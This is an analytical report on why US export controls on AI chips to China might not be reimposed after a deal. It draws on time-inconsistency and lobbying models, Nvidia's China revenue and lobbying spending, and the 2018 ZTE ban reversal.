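# Chipmakers' China revenue and lobbying as obstacles to reimposing US chip export controls

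## Why a promise to reimpose chip controls may not be kept

The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022, when the Biden administration cut off Chinese access to the most powerful chips to keep them from China's military and surveillance agencies (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American firms across the semiconductor supply chain could sell a range of products in China, which earned them revenue and also let China develop some competitive capabilities. Nvidia, the California firm whose chips train and run many of the world's AI systems, has the most at stake today. AMD, a smaller American rival, sells competing chips.

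Washington has since both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the US limits, and three months later it allowed them again. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25 percent of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes. The administration next moved to close this gap in November 2026, as Trump prepared for talks with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to Outlook India's *US-China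 AI Chip War* (2026).

Controls that change this easily could become part of a bargain. The United States would let China buy chips that it now withholds, and China would cooperate in return, for example in a joint AI project. If China broke its part of the deal, the United States would restore the controls, a step called snapback.

The bargain depends on China believing that the US would reimpose the controls if China broke the deal. There is some evidence that such beliefs matter between countries generally. Liu and Yang (2025) found in *International Power* that when a country becomes more able to disrupt another's trade, and its threats to do so become more credible, the two countries engage and negotiate more. In the case of chips, China has reason to doubt the threat, because by the time it broke the deal, American companies would be profiting from the deal and would have a strong reason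 to ask Washington to leave the controls off.

### Who can restore the controls

A president has the legal authority to reimpose chip controls in a day, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section says the president "shall control" exports of items under US jurisdiction, including exports within a joint venture or joint development agreement. The president could therefore control even chips sent to a joint AI project. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* section, the president acts through the secretaries of commerce, defense, state and energy and other agency heads. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and grants licenses, does most of the daily work.

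An export license is government permission for a particular sale abroad, and it can carry conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the procedure in its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* regulations. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application. If the agencies disagree, the dispute can go through up to three committees, and the head of an agency that loses in the last one may appeal to the president. A license generally runs for four years, but BIS can revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. It can also order the return of a shipment already on its way.

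BIS has other tools for chips that need no license. It can publish a new rule, add a buyer to the Entity List (its list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license), or send an is-informed letter. Such a letter tells one company that a product now needs a license, without any published rule. BIS sent these letters to chip companies in 2022, before that October's restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023).

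Ordinary administrative law would do little to slow the reimposition of chip controls. In the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section, Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public notice and comment and the usual provisions for court review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 licenses, took effect on publication (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A rule reimposing controls could take effect just as fast.

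Controls are somewhat easier to reimpose if the government relaxes them by granting licenses rather than by dropping the license requirement. If BIS drops the requirement for a chip altogether, the conditions attached to earlier licenses lapse for both the exporter and the foreign buyer.

A promise to reimpose chip controls is unlikely to fail for lack of legal power. A president can restore controls overnight but is also free not to, and the law gives industry good material for arguing against restoring them. The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* permits controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy." It treats national security as dependent on American leadership in technology, and that leadership as dependent on American firms' ability to compete in world markets. It also treats unilateral controls as generally less effective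 when the same goods are widely available from foreign sellers. A chipmaker that warns of losing the Chinese market to Chinese competitors is therefore raising a concern that Congress told officials to weigh.

### Promises that stop being worth keeping

A policy is time-inconsistent if it is best to announce in advance but stops being best for the government when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, calls a policy *consistent* if the government's choice in each period is the best one available, taking past decisions as given and assuming that it will choose in the same way later. Kydland and Prescott found that a consistent policy usually leads to a worse outcome than a plan the government could bind itself to follow.

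Two periods are enough to see why. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the decisions of the people who respond to them, and V the social goal that the government wants to maximize. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on the π₂ that they expect. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ will set

∂V/∂π₂ + (∂V/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

because x₁ is history by then. A government that could settle the whole plan at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

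(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂V/∂x₁ + (∂V/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term is the effect of the expected policy on what people decide beforehand. The two governments make the same choice only if the term is zero, which happens if expectations do not affect those decisions or if those decisions do not affect the goal.

In a chip deal, π₂ is the choice to reimpose controls and x₁ is China's choice to keep its word or break it. The extra term is deterrence, which is the reason for making the threat. Once China has broken the deal, that breach can no longer be deterred, so a president who considers only what is best from then on will ignore deterrence. Reimposing controls would still help protect the United States' reputation, which matters for other threats it will want to make. But the president must weigh that benefit against other priorities, and it may look small beside a quarter's lost sales.

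Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is for nobody to build houses there. If people were sure the government would never build dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect the houses once they are standing, so they build, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the dams. Chipmakers are in much the same position. A company that expects controls to stay off will build up its business in China, and that business then becomes a reason to keep the controls off.

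Even a farsighted government can have this problem. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the entire future at every step, but it has no mechanism to make later policymakers count the effect of their choices on decisions that other people made earlier. The problem doesn't require conflicting interests either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the original result holds even in a society of identical households. A snapback could therefore fail even without lobbying from Nvidia.

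### How profits gain political weight

Lobbying also makes the promise harder to keep, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the classic explanation of why chipmakers lobby so much more than the public. If everyone shares a benefit whether or not they helped to win it, each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Small groups whose members each have a lot to gain or lose can overcome this more easily. Suppose that restoring chip controls were worth $10 billion to the American public in added security. That is about $29 for each of roughly 340 million people, and a citizen who did nothing to support the controls would get the same $29. If the controls also cost chipmakers $9 billion in profit, a handful of companies would bear nearly all of the loss, and each could estimate how much it would save by lobbying successfully against them.

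Olson's argument fits chips imperfectly, because the public's interest in security, though diffuse, also has organized defenders. The Defense Department takes part in licensing decisions, and members of Congress build careers on being tough on China.

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes how a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen credits Hirschman with founding the study of how states shape trade for strategic advantage. Part of what Hirschman called the "influence effect" works through the partner's domestic politics. Exporters who depend on one large customer want their own government to stay on good terms with that customer, and they will say so without any prompting from abroad. Each additional chip order from China would give an American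 company another reason to oppose reimposing the controls.

China would probably see the value of buying more American chips. Liu and Yang also found that countries whose relations are worsening adjust their trade to build up power before the expected disputes. But the purchases would make China more reliant on American chips, which is a drawback if it plans to break the deal.

DeRemer explores how exporters' influence can pull trade agreements away from the public interest. Trade economists have tended to see that influence as healthy, because exporters lobby against industries that want protection from imports, but DeRemer questions whether it always is. In a chips-for-cooperation deal, the exporters would lobby for a larger market while the public bore the security risk.

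*Protection for Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1994) provides a model that can be used to quantify political weight. In the model, industry groups offer politicians contributions that depend on the policy chosen. Politicians care about both their total contributions and voters' welfare. Let *a* be the value they place on a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions.

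The model is about trade protection, but it carries over to a snapback without much strain. Say that China has broken the deal. Reimposing controls would bring a security benefit S, cost the chipmakers P in profits, and impose other costs D, such as Chinese retaliation against other American businesses. The country's net gain is S − P − D, which politicians value at *a*(S − P − D). The chipmakers would pay anything up to P to stop it. Politicians therefore hold firm only if *a*(S − P − D) is greater than P, which rearranges to:

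S > (1 + 1/*a*)P + D

The government reimposes controls only if **S > wP + D**, where w is the weight on industry profits, here 1 + 1/*a*.

### A worked example

Let the security benefit S be 10 and the other costs D be 3. The units are arbitrary.

| Profits at risk (P) | Weight on industry (w) | wP + D | S | Does the government reimpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| 9 | 1 | 12 | 10 | No |
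| 4 | 2 | 11 | 10 | No |

When the weight w is 1, the government values a dollar of chip profits the same as any other dollar. Even without the influence of lobbying, this government leaves the controls off when P is 9. Lobbying matters most when P is in the middle range. When P is 4, for example, the government leaves the controls off only if w is above 1.75.

Economists who fitted Grossman and Helpman's model to US trade barriers from 1983 were surprised to find that the government gave public welfare many times more weight than contributions, which would put w only a little above 1. Those barriers are a weak guide to AI chips in 2026, and contributions are only one way a company as large as Nvidia gets officials to listen. Still, the estimate is a reason to pay as much attention to the size of the profits as to the money spent on lobbying.

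Profits also change over the life of a deal. Suppose that P is 4 when the two governments sign and reaches 9 after some years of sales. The United States means its promise when it signs, and would carry out a snapback in the first year. But with w at 1, the threat is no longer credible once P passes 7, so China can escape it by waiting.

If access to the chips is worth 6 to China and cooperating reduces that value by 2, keeping the deal yields 4. Breaking it yields 0 if the controls return and 6 if they do not, so China will cooperate only if it expects a snapback. Because Nvidia publishes its accounts, China can work through the same inequality as the White House. If P is already 9 at the start, China will conclude that no snapback is coming and will have no reason to cooperate even on the first day. The United States can follow this reasoning too. It would get no cooperation in return for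 the chips, so it should sign only if it would have been happy to sell them anyway.

The example is too stark in one respect, because China can be deterred without being certain of a snapback. If it puts the chance at *q*, breaking the deal is worth 6(1 − *q*) on average, which is less than the 4 it gets from cooperating whenever *q* is above one third. A rather doubtful threat is therefore enough when China gives up only 2 by cooperating. If it gives up 5, *q* has to be above five sixths, and a threat that reliable is much harder to achieve.

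In another respect, the example makes the US threat look stronger than it is, because it assumes that a snapback leaves China with nothing. BIS can turn back a shipment at sea, but it cannot retrieve chips already running in a Chinese data center. If China has received chips worth 5 of the 6 by the time of the snapback, it does better by breaking the deal (5) than by keeping it (4), even when the snapback is certain. The threat is therefore strongest before most of the chips have arrived.

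### What the record would have to show

If chipmakers' China revenue is the obstacle to reimposing controls, Washington would be quicker to restore them when less money is at stake, given similar security risks. It would also relax controls after companies lobby, even when neither the security risk nor China's ability to retaliate has changed. Resistance to controls would fade if sales stopped for another reason, such as a Chinese decision to stop buying.

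Events in late 2026 come close to testing this. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November amid revelations that included an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the scandal has increased scrutiny from both parties of the company's influence in Washington, and *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (PBS News, 2026) reports that it has stirred debate over whether the controls are strict enough. In the inequality, w has probably fallen. P may also have fallen, at least for now, because Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China despite having US approval, as *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported on November 18. Controls should therefore be easier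 to tighten than they were a year earlier. If they are not, something other than revenue is keeping Washington from tightening them.

The clearest evidence against the revenue explanation would be a control that Washington imposed and kept despite heavy losses and determined lobbying. A reversal can also count against it, depending on the reason. A president who lifts a control to settle a trade dispute, or because China has threatened to cut off something American factories need, is responding to D. A president who comes to believe that selling the chips is safer than withholding them has revised S. Chipmakers would welcome either decision and might well claim credit for it. Becher reports that the H20 reversal of July 2025 came after intense lobbying by Huang, including meetings at the White House, but the timing alone does not show how much the lobbying mattered.

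None of the historical cases involved reimposing controls after a broken AI agreement between the US and China, so they bear on the question only by analogy. They also omit any controls a president decided not to propose for fear the chip industry would defeat them, so they will tend to understate the industry's influence.

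## What chipmakers earn in China and spend in Washington

Nvidia used to earn a quarter of its revenue in China and now earns a small fraction there, partly because export controls cut its sales in China and partly because its sales elsewhere grew fast. The figures below come from its annual and quarterly reports to US regulators. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2025 is roughly calendar year 2024. The China figures include Hong Kong and are based on the customer's billing address.

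| Fiscal period | China revenue ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 26% |
| 2023 | 5.8 | 27.0 | 21% |
| 2024 | 10.3 | 60.9 | 17% |
| 2025 | 17.1 | 130.5 | 13% |
| 2026, first half | 8.3 | 90.8 | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue from China nearly tripled between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, while China's share of its total revenue fell by more than a third. Sales of permitted chips such as the H20 helped revenue from China grow despite tighter controls. The share indicates how badly losing China would hurt Nvidia, while the dollar amount is closer to P, the profits at risk in the snapback inequality.

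AI chips made up most of that money by 2025. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, the H20 accounted for $4.6 billion of Nvidia's $5.5 billion in China revenue. The April 2025 ban stopped H20 sales, and they barely recovered after the government lifted it. Nvidia's total revenue in the third quarter was $57 billion, but only about $50 million of it came from the H20, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

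Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about double the total a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. In August Nvidia had told investors to expect total revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no revenue from data center computing chips in China. It expects $130 billion for the following quarter on the same assumption, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

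Nvidia's remaining sales in China are mostly of less advanced products, such as chips for gaming PCs. Its business outside data centers brought in $8.2 billion worldwide in the October quarter. If a quarter of that came from Chinese customers, it would be about $2 billion, or less than 2 percent of the company's revenue. A snapback aimed at AI chips would not affect most of those sales.

Billing addresses don't always show where chips end up. In fiscal 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but the company shipped less than 2 percent of its products there by value. Some Chinese demand is therefore recorded under other countries, including demand from Chinese firms that rent computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a large buyer based in Singapore, has faced investigation over allegations that it diverted advanced chips to China, which the company denies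 (Occhino 2026, *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*). Strict enforcement could cost Nvidia more than its reported China revenue suggests.

### Companies that depend on China more

Several other chip companies do a much larger share of their business in China than Nvidia does. These approximate shares come from their annual reports, and the companies do not all calculate them the same way.

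| Company | Main products | Fiscal year | China's share of revenue | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 2025 | 13% | Billing address |
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | 2024 | 24% | Billing address |
| Qualcomm | Phone chips | 2024 | 46% | Customer headquarters |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking tools | 2025 | 30% | Destination of the tools |
| Lam Research | Chipmaking tools | 2025 | 34% | Destination of the tools |
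| KLA | Chipmaking tools | 2025 | 33% | Destination of the tools |
| ASML | Chipmaking tools | 2024 | 36% | Destination of the tools |

AMD's 24 percent came to about $6.2 billion, but most of it had little to do with AI. When the government began requiring licenses for AMD's China AI chip in April 2025, the company expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue that year. The rest was largely from processors for PCs and servers. Qualcomm's figure includes chips for Chinese phone brands that sell many of their phones abroad.

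The toolmakers sell the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Washington has restricted advanced tools since October 2022, but Chinese factories could still buy older types, and they stocked up. China's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose from 27 percent in fiscal 2023 to 37 percent in fiscal 2024 before falling back. ASML, a Dutch company subject to Dutch controls as well as American pressure, expected China to provide only about 20 percent of its sales in 2026.

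If a deal relaxed controls only on AI chips, reimposing them would directly threaten little of this money. But China could retaliate against any of these companies, and the resulting losses would count toward D, the other costs of a snapback. Qualcomm and the toolmakers could have stronger reasons than Nvidia to ask Washington to avoid a fight.

### Why lobby for sales that do not exist yet

The revenue Nvidia hopes to earn in China would justify a lot of lobbying, though its current revenue there would not. In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year if it could sell competitive products there, and he expected the market to grow by about half the following year. His estimate assumes that Washington would allow sales of competitive chips and that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy them, and Huang had an obvious interest in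 giving a large number. Even so, $50 billion is nearly three times Nvidia's revenue in its best year in China.

If Nvidia won half of that market, its revenue there would be $25 billion a year. Its company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, is about 75 percent. If the US government took 25 percent of the revenue, as it has demanded for the H200, Nvidia would keep about $12.5 billion before its other expenses. A lobbying budget of $5 million a year would pay for itself if it raised the chance of those sales by 0.04 percentage points.

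The calculation leaves out a limit on supply. When Nvidia can sell every chip that its suppliers can make, a chip sold in China may be one that an American customer would have bought, so the extra profit from China is much smaller. Nvidia is trying to get more supply, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The profit at risk from a snapback would be greatest in a slump, when Nvidia had chips to spare and China was one of the few buyers left.

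Besides protecting any one year's sales, Nvidia lobbies to keep Chinese programmers using its software and to discourage controls that could spread to other countries. The second concern was urgent in January 2025, when the departing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. Part of Nvidia's lobbying surge in early 2025 was therefore meant to protect sales outside China. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

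Revenue a company hopes for carries less political weight than revenue it already has. Nvidia leaves AI chip sales to China out of its forecasts, so tightening the controls now would not make it miss a forecast, and few customers or employees would notice. A chips-for-cooperation deal would change that, because Nvidia would begin to include the sales in its forecasts and order supplies for them.

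### What the industry spends on lobbying

Nvidia spent little on lobbying in Washington until 2025. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying, puts its earlier spending at $350,000 a year, which fits 2023 better than 2024. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025) reports that Nvidia paid two lobbying firms $80,000 each in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, it would have spent $640,000 over the full year. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent close to $1 million.

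| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | About $350,000 |
| 2024 | About $640,000, at the first quarter's rate |
| 2025 | About $5 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.25 million |

Nvidia's lobbying spending was highest in the third quarter of 2025, at $1.9 million according to Legis1. Quiver Quantitative gives $1.46 million for the fourth quarter. Spending in the first half of 2026 continued at about the 2025 rate, so the increase seems to have lasted. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the increase as part of a wider push by technology companies, which spent record amounts and visited the White House often.

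These totals cover every subject on which a company lobbies, because federal law does not require a breakdown. In its first-quarter lobbying report, Nvidia (2026) lists export controls and chip bills under trade, one of five subject areas that also include energy, defense and the workforce. Nvidia's disclosed spending on export controls can therefore be no higher than its totals.

In the same report, Nvidia's lobbyists listed contacts on trade with both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two White House offices that deal with economic policy and technology. They did not list the Defense, Energy or State departments under trade, although all three may review export license applications. Nvidia apparently concentrated on Congress, Commerce and the White House.

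Several of the lobbyists used to work in Congress or the executive branch. One of the five named in the report was a deputy assistant at the Office of the US Trade Representative and then worked in the first Trump White House. Another was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman. Nvidia has also hired outside firms. According to Legis1, one registration added ten lobbyists, including a former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader and, it appears, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export-control bills.

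The industry's trade groups spend less. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, spent a record $1.8 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *Brian Mast*. SEMI (2026), whose members include many toolmakers, reported spending $470,000 in the second quarter of 2026. It lobbied on export licensing and on bills about chip security and toolmaking controls, but also on drones, chemicals and the right to repair. AMD pays one outside lobbying firm $80,000 a quarter, according to Legis1, in addition to any spending on its own lobbyists.

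This spending is tiny beside the sums at stake. In the October 2026 quarter, Nvidia took in about $53 million an hour, or the equivalent of its 2025 lobbying budget every six minutes. Political scientists have long puzzled over such gaps. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder argued that companies would give far more if contributions reliably bought policy. Nvidia could easily afford to spend a hundred times as much on lobbying, so its small budget suggests that another dollar of formal lobbying buys little, or that the company gets more from other kinds of access.

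### Tim Teter's campaign

The most detailed account of how Nvidia uses that access is CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (December 1, 2026). It reports that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. He did part of this work at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he has long sat on the board.

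Turner, who recounts the findings, puts 2025 lobbying spending at nearly $5 million for Nvidia and $1.8 million for the association. Those add up to less than $7 million, so the $10.5 million must cover a longer period or more organizations. Both figures also include lobbying unrelated to China, so the amount spent lobbying on chip sales to China was probably well below $10.5 million.

Turner also reports that Nvidia went from 4 lobbyists in 2022 to 34. Nvidia named only 5 in-house lobbyists in early 2026, so most of the 34 probably work for outside firms.

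The report's findings about access matter more than those about money. Three people with knowledge of Teter's communications said he spoke with senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. Lutnick's department includes BIS, which would carry out a snapback. If the account is right, a company that stood to lose from a snapback would hear about it early and have many chances to argue against it.

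Much of this contact would not appear in the spending totals. Under federal lobbying law, an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying. Nvidia named neither Teter nor Huang among its lobbyists for the first quarter of 2026. Conversations between the company's most influential people and the government can therefore go unreported, though the two men's absence from the list is not a sign of wrongdoing. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, asks Nvidia for a yearly report on its lobbying payments.

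Former insiders told CBS that Teter took over the trade association for Nvidia's purposes. One former official said he had co-opted it to oppose stricter controls, and another described him as an "aggressive attack dog." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the association a very vocal advocate of looser controls. The association had reason to oppose broad controls even without Teter, because Qualcomm and other members also earn a lot in China. He may have pushed it to focus more on AI chips, which matter much more to Nvidia than to most members.

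Some of his role in lobbying is also routine. Nvidia's *Public Policy Engagement* (2025) requires the general counsel and other officials to approve certain political and lobbying activities in advance.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports insiders' claims that Commerce leaders obstructed smuggling investigations and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI instead. These claims do not establish that Nvidia asked Commerce leaders to intervene. If the claims are true, a snapback could fail even after the president ordered it, because the department might not enforce it fully.

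### Access to the president and the ballroom gift

Huang does much of the lobbying himself. On December 3, 2025, he met separately with Trump and with Republican senators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Some senators called the discussion productive, but John Kennedy of Louisiana remained skeptical about selling advanced chips to China. Democrats, who had not been invited, wanted Huang to testify in public. Trump announced the H200 decision five days after the meetings. Huang's efforts to persuade Trump on the H200 frustrated national security officials, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Occhino.

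Nvidia also donated to one of Trump's favorite projects, a new White House ballroom. Huang acknowledged the donation in October 2025 without giving the amount. The *Washington Post* later put it at $25 million and reported that the company had asked to remain anonymous, according to Occhino. That is about five times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025, and the lobbying totals exclude it because a gift to a building project is not a lobbying expense.

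The donation is well documented, but its effect on policy has to be inferred. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has linked it to Trump's handling of the intelligence allegations about Huang, which is a separate issue from chip sales. Trump did intervene in that case. He told CNBC that he "made the deal" that returned Huang to his job in November 2026, and Nvidia's board said it had received input from senior levels of the government before voting. Neither statement links his help to the donation.

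A gift to the White House ballroom is unlikely to have caused the government's decision to let H20 sales resume, because the White House announced the project on July 31, 2025, about two weeks after that decision. The H200 approval came after the donation, which may have added to Huang's goodwill with the president, but he had already won the H20 reversal without it.

Nvidia would have influence even if it gave no money. Its shares rose more than 30 percent on the day of Huang's return, adding nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to Occhino. A president who measures his success by the stock market has reason to avoid frightening Nvidia's investors. They currently have little reason to worry about China, since the company has told them to expect no AI chip revenue from there.

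### Who lobbies for controls

Some wealthy companies want stricter controls. The AI developer Anthropic has repeatedly argued for tighter limits on chip sales to China. It spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). In February, it announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules and export controls on AI chips.

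Anthropic also spends its lobbying money on several causes, and chip controls may account for a small part of the total. The subjects that it and OpenAI reported to Congress include cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the controls too, because they hold back its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers.

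In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve US buyers before selling advanced chips to China. Microsoft supported it publicly, while officials at Amazon's cloud division told Senate staff privately. Congress nevertheless left the measure out of that year's defense bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a massive lobbying win for Nvidia. Both Microsoft and Amazon spend more on lobbying than Nvidia does. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon spent about $4.36 million and Microsoft $2.69 million on lobbying across all subjects.

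Nonprofit groups argue for controls mainly on security grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, campaigned for the GAIN AI Act, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has published research in favor of limits on chip sales. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money" in AI policy is on the side of no regulation. His complaint does not describe the fight over chip exports, though it may be fair about AI regulation in general.

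This opposition could make a snapback more credible, since some large companies would gain from one. Microsoft and Amazon would welcome a halt to exports to China if chips were scarce. But their support would be least dependable in a slump, when Nvidia would most want to sell to China, because they could then buy all the chips they needed and would have little reason to oppose their main supplier's exports.

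## ZTE in 2018, Huawei from 2019 and the chip rules of 2023

The United States included a snapback in its 2017 settlement with ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment. In March of that year, ZTE admitted 380 violations of US export rules in supplying Iran and North Korea and agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties. BIS also imposed a seven-year ban on American exports to the company but suspended it. BIS could activate the ban if ZTE lied or committed more violations.

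### A ban that lasted 89 days

ZTE broke the terms over a minor matter, the discipline of 39 employees involved in the violations. It had told the government that it had disciplined them or soon would. When BIS asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described. All but one of the employees had also received their bonuses.

ZTE argued that it would have been irrational to risk destroying the company to avoid sending some letters and docking some pay. Richard Majauskas, the acting head of export enforcement, answered in his order, printed in the Federal Register (2018), that ZTE had taken illogical risks throughout the investigation. On April 15 he activated the full ban, which was to run until March 2025. He had warned the company 33 days earlier that he might.

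Most American suppliers had only a modest amount at stake. A ZTE official, who had good reason to stress the damage, said the company paid over $2.3 billion to 211 US exporters in 2017 (Reuters, *China's ZTE paid over $2.3 billion to U.S. exporters last year*, 2018). Qualcomm expected the lost sales to lower its earnings by 3 cents a share that quarter. A few small companies, which had less influence in Washington than the largest suppliers, depended on ZTE much more. Acacia Communications, a Massachusetts maker of optical parts, earned 30 percent of its 2017 revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell 36 percent on the day of the ban, according to Xinhua Silk Road.

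The ban hurt ZTE far more, and the company suspended its main operations within weeks. Chinese officials raised the matter with a visiting American trade delegation in early May, and Xi Jinping raised it with Trump by phone on May 8. Zheng's *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’* recounts the call as described in the memoir of John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time. In Bolton's account, Trump said he had told Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross to work something out. Xi replied that he would then owe Trump a favor, and Trump said he was doing it because of Xi. Bolton had fallen out with Trump before publishing the memoir, but the columnist Wang Xiangwei had described the call as a plea for ZTE a year before it came out.

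Trump announced the change of course on May 13, complaining of "too many jobs in China lost" (Trump 2018, *Tweets of May 13, 2018*). American politicians asked why Chinese jobs were his concern. The next day he added that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and mentioned the trade deal he was negotiating and his relationship with Xi, according to Good Authority's *China’s ZTE has long been on Washington’s radar*. He was also seeking China's help with North Korea at the time.

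ZTE signed a new settlement in June. It paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and agreed to replace its management and board. It also accepted a new suspended ban, this time for ten years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted the original ban on July 13, according to its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

### Congress tries to restore the penalty

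A bipartisan group of senators tried to overrule the president with an amendment to the annual defense bill. The amendment, which Senator Chris Van Hollen's office published in *Van Hollen Announces Bipartisan ZTE Amendment on Defense Bill*, would have restored the ban automatically on the day the bill became law. Trump could then have lifted it only after certifying to Congress that ZTE had obeyed US law for a year and was cooperating with any investigations, and then waiting another 30 days.

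The Senate passed the defense bill with this language on June 18 by 85 votes to 10. Baker Donelson's *Senate Passes Defense Authorization Bill, Including Penalties on China's ZTE* shows that senators were voting on the whole $716 billion bill, so the margin doesn't show how many would have defied Trump over ZTE alone. The House bill only barred the government from buying ZTE's products. In July, negotiators from the two chambers dropped the export ban and kept limits on government purchases.

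Several explanations for the retreat have some support, and none of them gives chipmakers a large part:

- The White House lobbied hard against the ban, according to congressional sources in Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018).
- Congress's budget office counted the ban as a cost, because the government would lose about $1.3 billion from ZTE's fine. One of the same sources thought that Democrats were happy to use this as cover.
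- Senator Marco Rubio said that giving way on ZTE was the price of a separate deal to tighten the screening of foreign investment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018) reported.
- House Republicans did not want to undercut Trump during his trade talks with China, according to Axios' *Behind Congress's cave on penalizing ZTE* (2018).

The ZTE case is therefore a reason to doubt snapbacks, but only weak evidence that revenue prevents them. In the inequality, P was small, and D was large because Trump wanted Xi's help on trade and North Korea. The severity of the penalty added to D. A ban that threatened to close a company with almost 75,000 employees was bound to bring a personal appeal from Xi, and a milder penalty might have survived.

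American companies may also have had more to gain from pleasing Beijing than from selling to ZTE. Qualcomm was waiting for Chinese approval to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP for $44 billion. The day after Trump's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had restarted their stalled review. Fortune (2018), which cited the report, noted that the two events might be unconnected. China never approved the purchase, and Qualcomm abandoned it in late July. James Lewis, a former Commerce official, told Axios that the United States had failed to get anything in return for sparing ZTE.

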